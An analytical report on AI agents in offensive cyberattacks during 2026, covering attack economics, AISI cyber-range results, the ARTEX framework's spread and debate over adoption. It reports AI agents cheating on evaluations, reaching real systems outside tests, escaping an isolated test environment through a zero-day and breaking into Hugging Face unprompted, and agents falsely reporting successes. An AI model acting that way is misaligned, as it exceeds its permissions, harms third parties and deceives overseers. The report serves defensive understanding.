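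Anthropic's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent does not measure *h* exactly, but if it did, the maximum speed-up would be five to ten times. The formula also assumes that the total work stays the same, that people take as long over their part as before, that people and agents take turns, and that attacks succeed as often as before. Each assumption can fail. If agents invent results and the operator has to spend five extra hours checking them, the human part of a 100-hour attack rises from ten hours to 15, and the maximum speed-up falls from ten times to less than seven. If an agent needs approval while the operator is asleep, the attack is delayed by hours. But a good summary from an agent could let the operator decide faster than before. Operators can also stop approving steps altogether, so *h* is partly their own choice.

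### One operator and many attacks

The formula describes how quickly one attack can finish, which matters to the defenders trying to stop it. The total number of attacks depends instead on how many hours an operator spends on each, because the operator can make decisions about other targets while the agents work on one.

Delegating most of an attack to agents lets an operator carry out many more attacks, even if the agents are slow. Suppose an attack takes ten hours of an operator's time and 90 hours of an agent's, and the agent works no faster than a person. A single attack still takes 100 hours, but the operator can supervise ten at once and complete about ten in the time that one used to take.

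The same calculation with Anthropic's two examples suggests that one person could run roughly 20 to 30 such tasks at once. This is an upper estimate because it assumes that no two agents need a decision at the same time and that the operator never tires or confuses one network with another.

An operator can save even more time by making one decision for many targets. Suppose it takes ten hours to choose a goal and set up a framework, and six minutes to review the results for each target. A single target then takes the operator just over ten hours. With 200 targets, the preparation comes to three minutes each, so the operator spends nine minutes per target. Compared with the original 100 hours, the human share falls from about 10 per cent to 0.15 per cent, and the maximum gain rises from about ten times to more than 600 times, without any improvement in the agents.

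The Hacker News reports that the security company CrowdStrike linked a group based in China to an October campaign that used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations. The attackers planted malware at nine of them. A success rate below 5 per cent matters much less to a group that can attack 200 targets at once than to a team that spends a week on each.

People still direct nearly all known attacks, so the first premise is right. The main exception is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which nobody had told to attack the company. But the conclusion that a shortage of operators limits the number of attacks is much weaker than when people also did the labour. It holds best for espionage against well-defended organisations, where operators may have to make separate decisions for each network.

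A lack of skill could still limit attackers who have enough people. CSIS argues that less skilled operators often fail to recognise mistakes in a model's output, and cites CrowdStrike's view that moderately resourced groups gain the most from AI. But Anthropic found in September that individuals were sustaining campaigns against many victims, which would have taken several skilled operators a year earlier. These accounts are compatible if agents became more reliable and ready-made frameworks spread between spring and autumn. Anthropic also sees only the attackers who try to get useful work out of Claude, and it reports on the most notable ones.

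### Why cheaper labour creates new victims

Cheaper labour also changes whom attackers find worth attacking. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley questioned the traditional assumption that a defender has to block every possible attack. He pointed out that close to two billion people used the internet and many neglected basic security, yet only a small fraction seemed to become victims each year.

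Herley explained this by how the cost of an attack grows with the number of victims. A scalable attack, such as a fraudulent email sent to millions of people, costs almost the same however many people receive it. A targeted attack requires effort for each victim, so it reaches far fewer people. Targeted attackers therefore need victims who are worth much more than average, and must be able to identify them in advance. A follow-up, *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), gives the example of a bank customer whose password is their dog's name. Learning the name might open that one account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

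In its simplest form, an attack pays when

*p* × *G* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of success, *G* is the gain if the attack succeeds, and *C* is the cost of attacking one target. An attacker may be perfectly able to break into a small business and still leave it alone because the expected gain is too low. *Security, Cybercrime and Scale* extends the point to financially motivated crime in general: many attacks that are technically possible are not worth carrying out.

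AI agents reduce *C*. In an invented example, a gang succeeds with one attack in 20 and values its members' time at $50 an hour. An attack that takes 100 hours of human work costs $5,000. If people supply 10 per cent of the work and the gang pays $100 for AI models, the cost falls to $600, and at 1 per cent it falls to $150. The table shows the average profit or loss per attempt.

| Victim and ransom | Expected gain | People do all the work | People do 10% | People do 1% |
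|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food wholesaler, $200,000 | $10,000 | +$5,000 | +$9,400 | +$9,850 |
| Dental practice, $20,000 | $1,000 | −$4,000 | +$400 | +$850 |
| Corner shop, $4,000 | $200 | −$4,800 | −$400 | +$50 |

When people did all of the work, the dental practice was safe because it was too small to be worth attacking. It becomes a worthwhile target when people do 10 per cent of the work, and the corner shop becomes one at 1 per cent, even though neither is any easier to break into. Dental practices and corner shops are also far more common than food wholesalers, and less likely to employ anyone to look after security.

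This could happen even if agents were less reliable than people. If automation reduced the success rate from one in 20 to one in 100, the expected gain from attacking the dental practice would fall to $200, still more than the $150 cost. The gang would also have to negotiate, but only with victims it had successfully attacked. If each negotiation took eight hours and one attack in 20 succeeded, negotiating would add an average of $20 to the cost of each attempt, and attacking the corner shop would still be just profitable.

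Some attackers have reduced their costs further by making other people pay for the AI. Anthropic describes a political activist who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen access keys. In another case, a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days by repeating one successful method with small changes for each company. Herley would have counted those changes as part of the effort per victim that kept targeted attacks rare.

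A gang may put off a profitable attack if it has more profitable targets. Suppose there are 100 wholesalers in the region and the gang's members can work a combined 40 hours a week. If each attack takes 100 hours, the gang needs almost five years to try every wholesaler and never has a reason to consider a less profitable target, such as a dental practice. Cutting the time per attack to ten hours would let it try them all within 25 weeks.

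## Why success in tests does not carry over directly to defended networks

How much a gang gains from cheaper attacks depends on how often the attacks succeed, and the rate of one in 20 used above was invented. Most public measurements of AI agents' success come from simulated networks. The argument's third premise is that agents do better on these than they would on a real network, where somebody may be watching and a mistake can lose them their access. The evidence for this was strong in April 2026 but is weaker now, because agents have since succeeded against a much better protected network, although nobody was actively defending it.

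### What a simulated network measures

Researchers often test hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model exploits a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden item. These challenges test one skill at a time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses cyber ranges to find out whether an agent can combine skills in a long attack. A cyber range is a controlled, simulated network that mimics real systems. The agent works through it alone, over many steps, towards a goal such as finding a protected piece of data.

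One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

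AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had been given access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. The test range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms.

A real company might have responded. At the food wholesaler, a burst of failed sign-ins at three in the morning could lead a technician to disconnect the ordering system, and the attackers would lose their foothold. In the range, an agent could try again. Real networks also contain things a test designer would not think of, such as a former employee's undocumented warehouse program. AISI's early ranges always had a way in, because the designers had put one there.

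*From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde and Mendes, 2026) makes a similar criticism of tests for AI penetration-testing agents. Most tests set a predefined goal in a simplified setting, so they give little guidance on which agent will do best against real targets. The paper proposes counting the confirmed vulnerabilities an agent finds in a complex target.

Agents can also cheat on tests. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. An agent that succeeds by exploiting a flaw in the test has not shown that it could break into a company's network.

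Tests can understate ability too, because they usually limit how much computing an agent may use. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that performance rose with the computing budget and did not level off. An attacker who expects a large ransom can afford more computing than the testers allowed.

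### Results since the spring

In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the model also succeeded in three of ten attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had finished before. These results meant that AISI needed harder tests.

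AISI's hardest simulated network so far is Zero Energy, which represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software that monitors individual machines for malicious activity. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) emphasises that, unlike The Last Ones, the network has no deliberately planted route to compromise.

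Agents started with a connection to the network but no password, and had to gain administrative control of the research section. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

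GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, a far better result than three in ten against a weaker network. This doesn't prove that it would always succeed, since a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would succeed in all 12 runs about one time in 20. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The models succeeded by forming hypotheses about services they could not immediately break, designing experiments to test those hypotheses, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. It is direct evidence that agents can succeed even where no designer has left them something to find, and it suggests that an undocumented warehouse program is less of an obstacle than it seemed.

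According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the test did not cover active defence because no human or AI responded to incidents. AISI also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI disabled the models' own safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them.

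Other differences from real networks may have made the test harder. Zero Energy had no employees for an attacker to trick and none of the neglected old systems that accumulate in most companies. AISI also notes that better scaffolding, a larger budget or human steering could have improved the agent's results.

Real networks can be easier to enter than simulated ones. During security evaluations in summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests. In most cases they used basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). The third premise is therefore much stronger for a bank with a night shift of security analysts than for the wholesaler.

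### Why long attacks fail, and how that can change suddenly

Agents might also do worse in long attacks than in short tests because small failure rates add up. Suppose an attack has *n* steps, the agent must complete every one, and each step succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened at the others. Then:

probability of completing the attack = *p*ⁿ

An agent that is 95 per cent reliable at each of 32 steps completes the whole attack only 19 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent reliability, it succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. An agent can therefore do very well in tests of single skills and still fail in most attempts at a complete attack.

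By the same formula, small gains in reliability per step can quickly remove this obstacle. At 99 per cent reliability per step, the agent completes about 72 per cent of attacks. Mythos Preview's improvement from three successes in ten attempts to six would require its reliability per step to rise only from 96.3 to 98.4 per cent. A test of single skills might not detect a gain that small.

Real attacks don't follow the formula exactly. At 96.3 per cent reliability, an agent would complete about 18 steps on average before failing or finishing, but Mythos Preview averaged 22 in April. With only ten attempts, the difference could be chance, or a few difficult steps late in the attack may have caused most of the failures.

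A bigger problem is that the formula allows only one try at each step. An agent that can try three times, with an 80 per cent chance each time, gets past a step 99.2 per cent of the time. Over 32 steps, the extra tries raise its chance of success from less than 0.1 per cent to 77 per cent. Alternative routes have a similar effect. If two unrelated ways to obtain an administrator's password each work 60 per cent of the time, an agent that tries both succeeds 84 per cent of the time.

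Defenders can take away these extra tries by removing the attacker from the network after a failed one. The table gives the probability of completing 32 steps, with up to three tries at each, for different chances that a failed try leads to removal.

| Chance that a failed try ends the attack | Agent succeeds on 80% of tries | Agent succeeds on 95% of tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77% | More than 99% |
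| 10% | 38% | 84% |
| 50% | 2% | 44% |
| 100% | Less than 0.1% | 19% |

The top row resembles a test range without defenders, and the bottom row uses the original formula. The same agent can succeed in three quarters of its attacks or in almost none, depending on how the victim responds. But a more reliable agent fails less often, so defenders get fewer chances to notice it. Against defenders who catch half of all failures, raising the success rate per try from 80 to 95 per cent makes the agent about twenty times as likely to succeed overall.

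Retries help only if failures are partly due to chance. An agent that can't work out how an unfamiliar service behaves will fail however often it tries. On Zero Energy, one model failed every run and its successors completed all of theirs. The older model may have lacked an ability that at least one step required. In such cases, a success rate of zero doesn't show how close the next model is to succeeding.

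AISI also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long human experts take to do them. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its November 2025 estimate of every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then significantly exceeded that 4.7-month trend.

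### The cost of being noticed

Agents have improved less at avoiding detection than at breaking in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests that the AI security company Irregular carried out with OpenAI. In one set, the models attacked real, current software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several zero-days in widely used products. In separate tests of evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 per cent.

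Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", and the model solved none of the challenges in the most difficult category. This seems to conflict with the model's results on Zero Energy, which AISI also describes as hardened. The difference may be because Irregular's challenges often required finding a new flaw in a single up-to-date product, while a network of many machines gives an agent more places to look for a mistake.

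Other models have similar trouble staying hidden. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) tested eight models released before GPT-6 Astra, and none completed its task without giving itself away in more than 54 per cent of runs. The instructions did not ask the models to be discreet, so the figure reflects their default behaviour more than their ability to hide.

AISI came closer to the conditions of a defended network when it tested its own systems. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes a two-week exercise on a copy of the institute's cloud research platform, with the same detection systems as the original. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. One model found a way to do this by chaining five independent steps, for less than £150. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed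 the flaw.

A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity. A more advanced system flagged some of it as abnormal, including repeated attempts to assume other credentials. Monitoring can therefore catch an agent, but only if the organisation has suitable software and somebody acts on the alert in time. The exercise did not test whether anyone would act in time, because AISI ran the attack itself.

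### Two attempts to connect test scores with real attacks

A high test score may make little difference to real attacks if the test covers work that attackers already found easy. To identify the hard work, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind first used their 12,000 cases and records of other major attacks to select seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing and ransomware. They then looked for bottlenecks, meaning stages that took attackers a lot of time, effort or expertise. They analysed Mandiant's timelines of real intrusions and asked experts to estimate how demanding each stage of past attacks was relative to the others.

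They tested an early model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 50 challenges related to the bottlenecks. It solved 11, including one of the 12 hardest. They concluded that AI mainly made attackers faster and let them attack more targets, without giving them breakthrough abilities, but the Zero Energy results have made that conclusion outdated for the best models. They also found that evaluators concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and neglected reconnaissance, evasion and persistence (keeping access to a network after breaking in). This criticism has held up better. Persistence and evasion are among the abilities that matter most against a defended network.

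Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the harm directly in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. For each of nine kinds of attack, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They estimated these quantities first for attackers who make little or no use of AI, and then for attackers using AI systems with different scores on two hacking benchmarks.

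For one of the nine scenarios, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. Language models simulating experts supplied the estimates for the other eight, and a human expert checked these for implausible values. Random sampling combined the estimates into a range of possible annual losses.

The AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single quantity accounted for most of the increase. This matters for the third premise because losses can grow greatly even if the success rate improves only modestly. For example, if each of the four quantities rose by half, total harm would increase about fivefold.

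Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. Their experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers and attempts than about probabilities of success, and disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder. The model also can't be used to determine whether test results carry over to real networks, because that step relies on people's judgement.

### Whether divided networks hold

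Network segmentation is one defence that might be expected to hold even against very capable agents. A company divides its network into parts and restricts the traffic between them, so that an attacker who enters one part can't freely reach the others. If the wholesaler had done this, control of the ordering system would not have led directly to the backups. Murray and colleagues provide some indirect support for this. They estimated that AI helped attackers most with getting in, running malicious code and causing the final damage, rather than with moving between machines.

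The evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. In AISI's cloud exercise, the successful attack depended on a mistake in how the platform isolated users from one another. In Zero Energy, the faulty router let the models bypass part of the intended separation. Dawson and Wood describe how OpenAI's agents, before breaking into Hugging Face, escaped an isolated test environment by exploiting a zero-day in software that connected it to the outside.

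In each case, the agents got through a barrier that had a flaw, so these cases don't show whether agents could get through flawless segmentation. But specialists built all three environments, two of them specifically to contain or resist capable agents, and an ordinary company is unlikely to do better. Segmentation still adds steps to an attack and gives monitoring software more chances to detect it. It is safer to rely on segmentation to delay agents than to assume it will stop all of them.

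### More than 200 targets and nine with malware

CrowdStrike reported malware at nine of more than 200 targets in the October ARTEX campaign, and these figures are among the few from real networks. GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on Zero Energy was 100 per cent. The two results describe different things, so the difference between them does not measure how far tests exaggerate.

If the agents only checked most of the 200 targets for one particular weakness and moved on when they didn't find it, the low infection rate reflects how common that weakness was more than how capable the agents were. Malware infections are also an imperfect measure of success, because attackers may have entered other networks and copied data without planting malware, or decided that a network was not worth keeping access to. CrowdStrike could count only what it or the victims had discovered. Some of the nine infections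 may also have been the work of the people who oversaw the campaign.

The attackers probably put much less effort into each target than AISI's agents put into Zero Energy. At $168 each, 200 median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $34,000, which a state-backed group could easily afford. But a group looking for easy victims has no reason to spend 15 hours on a difficult one.

The models may have differed as well. Attackers' copies of ARTEX mostly used cheap Chinese models, whereas AISI tested two of the most capable models in the world with their safeguards off. In mid-2026, AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap stays the same, attackers will be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027.

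## How quickly attackers take up AI tools

The argument's second premise is that attackers are slow to use AI tools, even when they can download capable models and the tools work. That was a reasonable description of most attackers in early September 2026. Three months later, thousands of copies of one AI attack framework were running on the internet, and agencies in North America, Europe and Asia were warning about intrusions that used such tools.

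### Which causes of delay apply to attackers

The causes of slow diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor describe mainly affect lawful organisations, and the two writers have declined to apply them to attackers. Some of these causes may still slow some attackers, as the table sets out for each cause.

| Cause of delay | Criminal gang | State agency | Lone attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Weak. A failed attempt costs little | Strong in secret operations, where one mistake can expose months of work | Very weak |
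| Regulation | Very weak. The gang already breaks the law | Varies. Some agencies need legal approval for each operation | Very weak |
| Liability | Weak. Members risk prison with or without AI | Moderate. An agent that damages the wrong network can cause a diplomatic crisis | Weak, for the same reason as for a gang |
| Reorganisation | Moderate. Members have to change roles | Strong. Teams, budgets and chains of approval have to change | None. There is no organisation |
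| Habit | Strong while the old methods pay | Strong among experienced operators | Weak among newcomers |

Attackers who want money have the least need to test AI tools before using them. A gang whose agent reports a false password loses a few minutes, while a hospital that relies on a faulty sepsis tool may lose a patient. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) that frequent failures and invented results do little to hold such attackers back, because they want the largest total profit from many victims and don't mind which ones pay. This was a forecast, made in February. Attackers can also let their agents practise on real companies, a freedom that the developers of self-driving cars lacked.

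Like the owners of electrified factories, gangs have to reorganize their work to get the full benefit of a new tool. A gang that breaks into ten times as many companies needs more people to read stolen files and bargain with victims, or a new way of choosing whom to attack. Its members might install a framework in an afternoon but need months to make these changes. Early adoption may therefore cause only part of the eventual harm.

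### Why older methods were good enough

Habit is harder to dismiss, because a gang with a steady income has little reason to experiment. The best case for this view came from Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017. His *Machine Speed is a lie*, published on MalwareTech in early September 2026, mainly criticises companies that sell AI defences against supposedly AI-driven attackers. Hutchins had spent more than a decade studying criminals' infrastructure, including the source code of some of the largest operations, and concluded that most attackers were not adopting generative AI, "at least not yet".

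According to Hutchins, attackers want something that works, costs little and is easy to maintain, and they usually get it by buying a service. Criminal suppliers rent out malware and phishing kits and sell access to company networks. Hutchins considered nearly all of these services cheaper and much more effective than an AI system that a gang would have to maintain itself.

Simple scripts were another alternative to AI. Ransomware gangs had automated much of the initial break-in, but people still did most of the work between the first foothold and control of the network. Hutchins pointed out that attackers' routes through a network vary little from one company to the next, so a short program without any AI could probably handle this stage from end to end. Most gangs had not bothered to write one because they already succeeded often enough. Gangs that had passed up such a simple improvement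 for years were unlikely to rush to adopt AI, which was more expensive.

That inference depends on why the gangs did not use the automation. Hutchins attributed their decision to the time and money it would take to build. A gang that won't write a program may still download someone else's, particularly if it is free.

Hutchins also questioned the evidence that AI was already making attackers faster. The security company CrowdStrike measures breakout time, which is how long an attacker takes to get from a first foothold to a second machine or higher privileges. The average had fallen to 29 minutes by 2025, but it had been falling steadily since before ChatGPT existed. CrowdStrike also reported an 89 per cent increase in attacks by people who used AI, but did not show that AI had made attackers faster. Journalists and security companies spent weeks on PromptLock, which was described as the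 first AI-powered ransomware but turned out to be a university research project that nobody had used in an attack.

Other evidence from before the autumn is compatible with Hutchins's account. Of the accounts Anthropic banned for misusing its models, it rated 33 per cent as medium or high risk in the first half of the year to March 2026 and 56 per cent in the second half. This increase shows that people who misused AI were doing more dangerous things with it, but they could still have been a small proportion of all attackers.

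### The price of a successful attack

Hutchins's most concrete argument was about cost. In AISI's April test, Mythos Preview took over a simulated corporate network in three of ten attempts, and each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. At Anthropic's prices, Hutchins put an attempt at $2,500 to $12,500. The average cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate:

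$2,500 / 0.3 ≈ $8,000 and $12,500 / 0.3 ≈ $42,000

Hutchins wrote that a criminal could easily hire several human operators for that money. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours for the same network. At the $50 an hour assumed earlier for the food wholesaler's attackers, the expert would cost $1,000, so on those figures Hutchins was right that people were cheaper.

The upper estimate is too high for a typical attack, because the $12,500 figure prices every token as one the agent writes, and those cost more than tokens it reads. If the agent read nine tenths of the tokens, an attempt would cost $3,500 and a success about $11,700. A larger problem is that the estimate quickly went out of date. The newer version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in May succeeded twice as often, which would halve each estimate of the cost of a success if the cost of an attempt stayed the same.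 On the better-protected Zero Energy network, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at a median cost of $168, about a fiftieth of Hutchins's lower estimate.

Attackers can spend even less by choosing easier targets. In a laboratory test by the Dutch national cybersecurity agency, ARTEX took over an outdated GitLab server, which stores a company's program code, in 35 minutes for €2 (YAC News, *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says*, 2026). Taking over one machine with old software isn't directly comparable to breaking into a whole network, but criminals who don't care which company they break into can look for such machines. *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (Poireault, 2026) reports the security company Check Point's finding that attackers were running large campaigns with ARTEX for a few hundred dollars, although the agents still failed and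 falsely reported successes. *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes a hacker who reportedly used agents to breach more than 100 company websites, and its headline puts the cost at $50.

These prices exclude the operator's time, and cheap attempts may still produce few worthwhile break-ins. Even so, prices this low remove the main economic reason for avoiding agents. Hutchins's account of how attackers choose their tools can be correct and its conclusion can still become outdated, because the easiest option changes when somebody gives away a tool that automates most of the work.

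*AI malware* (Scholes, 2026) summarises an April interview about malicious software written with AI, in which Hutchins and a colleague at the security company Expel said that low-skilled attackers who use AI get low-quality results. The news site teiss later described a campaign in which a relatively low-skilled attacker used Claude and OpenAI's Codex against several organisations, with agents doing reconnaissance and analysing stolen data. Many similar attempts may have failed unnoticed, but this case shows that a lack of skill no longer rules out a serious attack.

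Hutchins promised in the MalwareTech essay to be the first to raise the alarm if major AI attacks began. As of early December 2026, Hutchins does not appear to have said publicly whether the autumn's attacks count as major AI attacks.

### ARTEX from July to November

Attackers had tried packaged AI frameworks before. The Hacker News reported the misuse of HexStrike in September 2025 and of CyberStrikeAI in March 2026. In late August 2026, IBTimes UK's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Told Cursor AI It Was a 'Test'* reported that the ransomware group Aurora had also used Cursor, a commercial coding agent, in attacks on seven companies. So at least one established type of gang had begun to adopt agents by the time Hutchins wrote.

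According to the FBI, ARTEX was released in July 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and attackers have used it since at least August. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) dates the release to August, which would make the interval even shorter. Poireault reports that a group, probably Chinese-speaking, used ARTEX with Claude against South Korean financial institutions from late September to early October. On 8 October, ARTEX's developer denied responsibility for the crimes and withdrew the code.

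Other people had already copied ARTEX when it was withdrawn. Someone published an English translation that day, and by 24 November programmers had made more than 6,900 copies of the translation on GitHub. On 21 October, Microsoft linked ARTEX to a Chinese state-aligned group's attack on customers of the software company ConnectWise. India's national response team warned on 4 November that another group was using ARTEX and two similar frameworks against financial and cryptocurrency businesses.

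The best data on how ARTEX spread come from its consoles, the web pages through which operators control it. Every version shows the same small icon in the browser, so researchers can find consoles by searching the internet for that icon. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that the security company Intezer found 8,427 exposed consoles between 1 June and 24 November. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after ARTEX was withdrawn. Fewer than ten new consoles appeared each week in August, compared with 900 to 1,300 a week after 8 October.

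The withdrawal did not stop ARTEX from spreading, though it may not have caused the increase. By subtraction, 831 consoles appeared before the withdrawal. At most a few dozen of these appeared in August, so most must date from September and the first week of October, which means use was already growing quickly. The withdrawal also coincided with the news about the South Korean attacks, from which many people learned that the tool existed and worked.

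Nobody knows how many of the consoles belonged to attackers, since researchers and professional penetration testers run ARTEX too. Intezer's total may also be too high because it counted internet addresses, so a console was counted twice if its owner moved it to another server. In an earlier count, in early November, Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 1,465 machines with exposed consoles. About 650 of them were in two blocks of identically configured machines, which left roughly 815 deployments that looked distinct. If the same proportion applied to Intezer's total, there would be about 4,700. But neither company could see consoles behind firewalls, and the FBI considers the true number of deployments likely to be significantly higher.

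Censys also found that 155 of the machines, or about 11 per cent, ran at least one other tool that it classifies as a threat. This count doesn't measure how many operators were criminals, because penetration testers use some of the same tools and a criminal might run ARTEX alone.

Installing a tool is also different from using it regularly, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out about chatbots. A substantial minority of the people who installed ARTEX seem to have kept using it. At the weekly rates above, roughly 3,000 to 4,000 consoles appeared by 25 October, early enough to reach 30 days before the count ended, and 1,458 lasted that long. That is between a third and a half, even though some attackers probably changed servers to avoid discovery. The median console stayed reachable for only eight days, but that figure includes consoles that appeared too late to reach 30.

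### Evidence that attacks rose

Consoles show that people had the tool, and government reports give some idea of how they used it. In late November, Britain's NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, but gave no figures. A few days later, the agency's chief technology officer wrote in *CTO at NCSC Summary* that agentic activity was "driving the tempo" of operations that week (Whitehouse, 2026). This is a first-hand impression of the agency's workload rather than a measurement.

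CISA's "numerous" incidents are no more precise, but the Swiss authorities gave a number. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports Switzerland's first five confirmed attacks with AI agents, four of which succeeded. Victims came forward voluntarily, so the total leaves out anyone who kept quiet or did not recognise that an agent was involved. The four successes are also weak evidence of the usual success rate, because companies are more likely to report an intrusion than a failed attempt. The Swiss agency added that the number of AI attack tools freely accessible online had nearly doubled since October, but that figure does not measure how many attacks took place.

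Italy's response team directly observed some cases in which agents broke into many systems within a few hours, but it did not give the number of systems. *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, 2026) reported on 19 November that a consultant in Canada spent a weekend taking calls from victims and found that the specialist firms he rang for help had no capacity left. A few large incidents can keep a small profession busy, so fully booked firms are weak evidence of how many attacks took place.

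Part of the apparent increase may come from closer attention. Once ARTEX became famous and agencies published its traces, investigators could recognise attacks they would previously have attributed to people. This affects the government reports more than Intezer's count, which did not depend on victims noticing attacks. The sources have different weaknesses but all show an increase, so attackers almost certainly did adopt agents much more widely. The number of additional attacks that resulted is still unknown.

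### Why the tools spread so quickly

The NCSC's explanation fits most of the evidence. In its view, attackers were combining widely available frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An API lets other software use a company's model, and these resellers sell access to it without permission.

The frameworks spared attackers the work of building an attack system. Hutchins had assumed that a gang would have to develop and maintain its own, which would cost more than renting a service. ARTEX users had to supply only a target and an objective, and the FBI warned that even people with minimal technical expertise could run complex operations with it. The developer had released it free of charge and could not withdraw it from circulation.

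Cheap models kept the running costs down. DeepSeek's Flash models dominated on the attackers' copies that analysts examined. The FBI attributes this to the models' balance of ability and price, and to the fact that they showed no visible safeguards when an operator described the work as penetration testing. Attackers who used them did not have to create false identities or find ways around a refusal, which they might have had to do with a leading American model.

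There is less direct evidence about resold access. Censys found software for routing or reselling access to models on 43 of the 1,465 machines (about 3 per cent), but this software also has legitimate uses. Some attackers steal computing power. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes a campaign that targeted companies' AI systems to obtain large amounts of model capacity at low cost.

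Packaging alone does not explain the timing, since HexStrike was available a year before the rise. ARTEX may have been easier to use, and its publicity brought in people who had never heard of earlier frameworks. Better open models probably mattered as well, because a framework that wastes the operator's time on false results with a weak model becomes useful with a better one. The available data can't separate these causes.

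The criminal service economy may now speed up the adoption of AI, which Hutchins expected it to delay. Sellers already offer a commercial version called ARTEX PRO. Collier, Clayton and colleagues found in *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2020) that much of the labour behind criminal services is routine maintenance and customer support. Agents could also do some of this work. Once a supplier of phishing kits or network access uses agents, all its customers benefit from AI, including those who have not adopted it themselves.

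### Who still adopts slowly

The article on Japan also shows that adoption was uneven. The security company TrendAI examined three attackers' servers. One attacker had divided nearly the whole operation among 44 agents, which tested at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan, in a short period in October. A second personally directed a 24-day campaign and used a language model to help plan and build tools. The third had run at least six campaigns since January and used AI only to develop tools and scripts. TrendAI described this operator as experienced, with established methods of automation.

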